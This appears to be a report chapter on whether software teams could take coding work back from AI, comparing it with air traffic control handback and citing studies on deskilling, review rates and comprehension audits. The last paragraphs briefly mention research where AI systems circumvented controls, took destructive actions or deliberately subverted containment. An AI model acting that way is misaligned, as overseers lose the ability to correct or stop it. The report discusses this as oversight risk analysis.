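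*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that people can delegate some functions with little consequence, but must stay able to perform others because they are expected to supervise or recover them. A company that never intends to calculate its payroll by hand again can let that skill go, provided it has another way to pay its staff. The ability to take a function back matters most where an organisation's plan for a failure relies on people to take over.

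### How much code people could write again

AI has taken over much of software development within about two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

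Both sources describe how much more people produce with AI, which gives only a rough idea of how much they could produce without it. Neither measures whether people could take the work back. If developers returned to their earlier pace, the manual capacity share would be one divided by the factor by which output grew.

| Measure of growth | Growth | Implied manual capacity share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
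| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | 13 |
| Anthropic research staff's own estimate of their output with AI compared with none | 4 times | 25 |
| Pull requests per developer at the company with the mandate | 2.09 times | 48 |
| The part of that company's growth that researchers attribute to AI | 1.46 times | 68 |

The range is too wide to use for planning. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and it expects the true gain was also somewhat below its staff's fourfold estimate. Both corrections would raise the share. The exact size of the 1.46 figure is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, although the estimate compares them with their own earlier output and removes the effect of company-wide changes.

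All four shares would be lower if developers had lost some of their old speed or did not know the code.

### Time, demand and unfamiliar code

If AI coding tools stopped overnight, finished software would keep running, so most companies could wait for days without harm unless they had to fix a fault or respond to an attack. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the jobs that train its models. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. A company that relied on two-hour repairs could be in trouble if one suddenly took three days.

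Managers can postpone most new features. At the company that He and colleagues studied, much of the pressure for more output came from a target that the chief technology officer had set by email and could presumably withdraw. Bug fixes are harder to postpone, and bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, while new features had grown 2.1 times. It is unclear whether the extra fixes were for old defects or for defects in AI-written code.

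Stopping demand also helps less in software than in air traffic control. A sector empties within minutes once aircraft stop entering, but code stays until somebody removes it, and people have to maintain what the AI wrote. The company's codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. If nobody knew the additional 2.5 million lines and a developer could study 250 lines an hour, learning them would take 10,000 hours, or 25 hours each for 400 developers dividing the work.

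That is less than a working week, so it might be feasible if nothing urgent happened in the meantime. But a developer who has read code once may not know why it is written that way, and the AI may also have rewritten much of the older code.

### Whether developers are still in practice

Developers learn about code partly by reviewing each other's changes. At the company with the mandate, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment from 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

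The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the developers had the AI available during this work, so the result doesn't measure their ability to work manually. Similarly, a quiet night with working separation software doesn't measure a controller's ability to separate aircraft without it.

Anthropic also uses Claude to review proposed changes, so an outage could remove both the main author and a reviewer. One employee told the company that they had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they don't understand why. The company chose these two remarks, so they can't show how common such experiences are, but the second sounds much like what a controller experiences after losing the picture.

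Experiments give some reason to expect a loss of ability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues that are closer to a sudden handback, because the researchers withdrew an AI assistant without warning. People who had been using it then solved 57 percent of fraction problems, compared with 73 percent among those who had never had it. Solving fraction problems is very different from dealing with a failing computer system, and neither set of experiments shows how much an engineer with ten years' experience forgets.

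Switching off the AI does not restore skills that staff have lost. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this loss "capability debris" and warns that an organisation may be short of skilled staff and unwritten knowledge. The organisation could try to hire practised developers, but if many companies relied on the same AI model, they would all be looking for the same people at once, much as neighbouring air traffic sectors would all need help if they lost the same software.

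*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that organisations give people some tasks that AI would otherwise do, choosing tasks that teach junior staff what they will need as supervisors. This resembles scheduled manual work for controllers, which can require managers to clear the airspace. It should be easier to arrange in software, where a slower developer delays only one change.

### Measuring understanding and speed

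Bodkin and colleagues propose checking directly whether developers understand work done by AI. Independent auditors would select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, development of that piece would stop until they could, and repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions. Developers would have to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but would not have to explain the inner workings of an AI model better than the field can.

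According to Bodkin and colleagues, the automation figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not measure staff understanding. The closest measure is how often people intervene in the AI's work, but a person who does not understand the code may still intervene because the result looks wrong.

An audit of this kind would test a team's understanding of its programs, which is something like the controller's picture of the traffic, but not its speed, since a team might explain a program perfectly and still take a month to change it by hand. A company could measure speed by removing the AI tools from randomly chosen teams for a week without warning, giving them faults to repair on a copy of its systems, and timing them. This would be far cheaper than the equivalent trial with controllers and would put no passengers at risk.

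### Where the comparison breaks down

Air traffic control has several advantages that most other functions lack. Its staff are licensed, instructors can stage a failure in a simulator, and researchers can count how often people fail to maintain the fixed separation minimum. Software has no equivalent minimum, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of quality miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

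Air traffic control managers can also keep aircraft on the ground, and everyone involved accepts that they sometimes will. Other organisations may find it harder to halt their operations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and technical means to stop an AI system, yet be reluctant to use them because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, experienced staff and tested procedures would make stopping less disruptive.

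Many other functions run by AI allow days for recovery, whereas a controller has minutes. With two days available, it hardly matters whether someone takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes to notice that the AI has stopped. Staff have time to read documents, consult colleagues and bring in help. The experiments on slow reactions therefore barely apply to these functions, while the evidence on lost skill and reduced staffing is more relevant.

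The comparison is weakest when an AI system goes wrong without stopping. Some of the air traffic experiments included software that missed a conflict, but none tested software that kept directing a whole sector badly. In that case, the safe time starts to run out with the first bad decision, which may come long before anyone notices. If 400 developers each produced 44.3 pull requests a month, they would produce about 17,700 in total. If an unnoticed fault affected 1 percent of those, people would have 177 changes to find and correct after a month, and other code might already depend on some of them.

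Controllers in the experiments also never faced software that resisted correction. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which AI systems circumvented controls or took destructive actions. If a system did this while people were trying to take over, a long safe time and practised staff would help only after somebody had stopped it. Researchers have proposed ways to contain AI systems that deliberately subvert their controls, but Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated in a safety case that these methods are enough for powerful systems.
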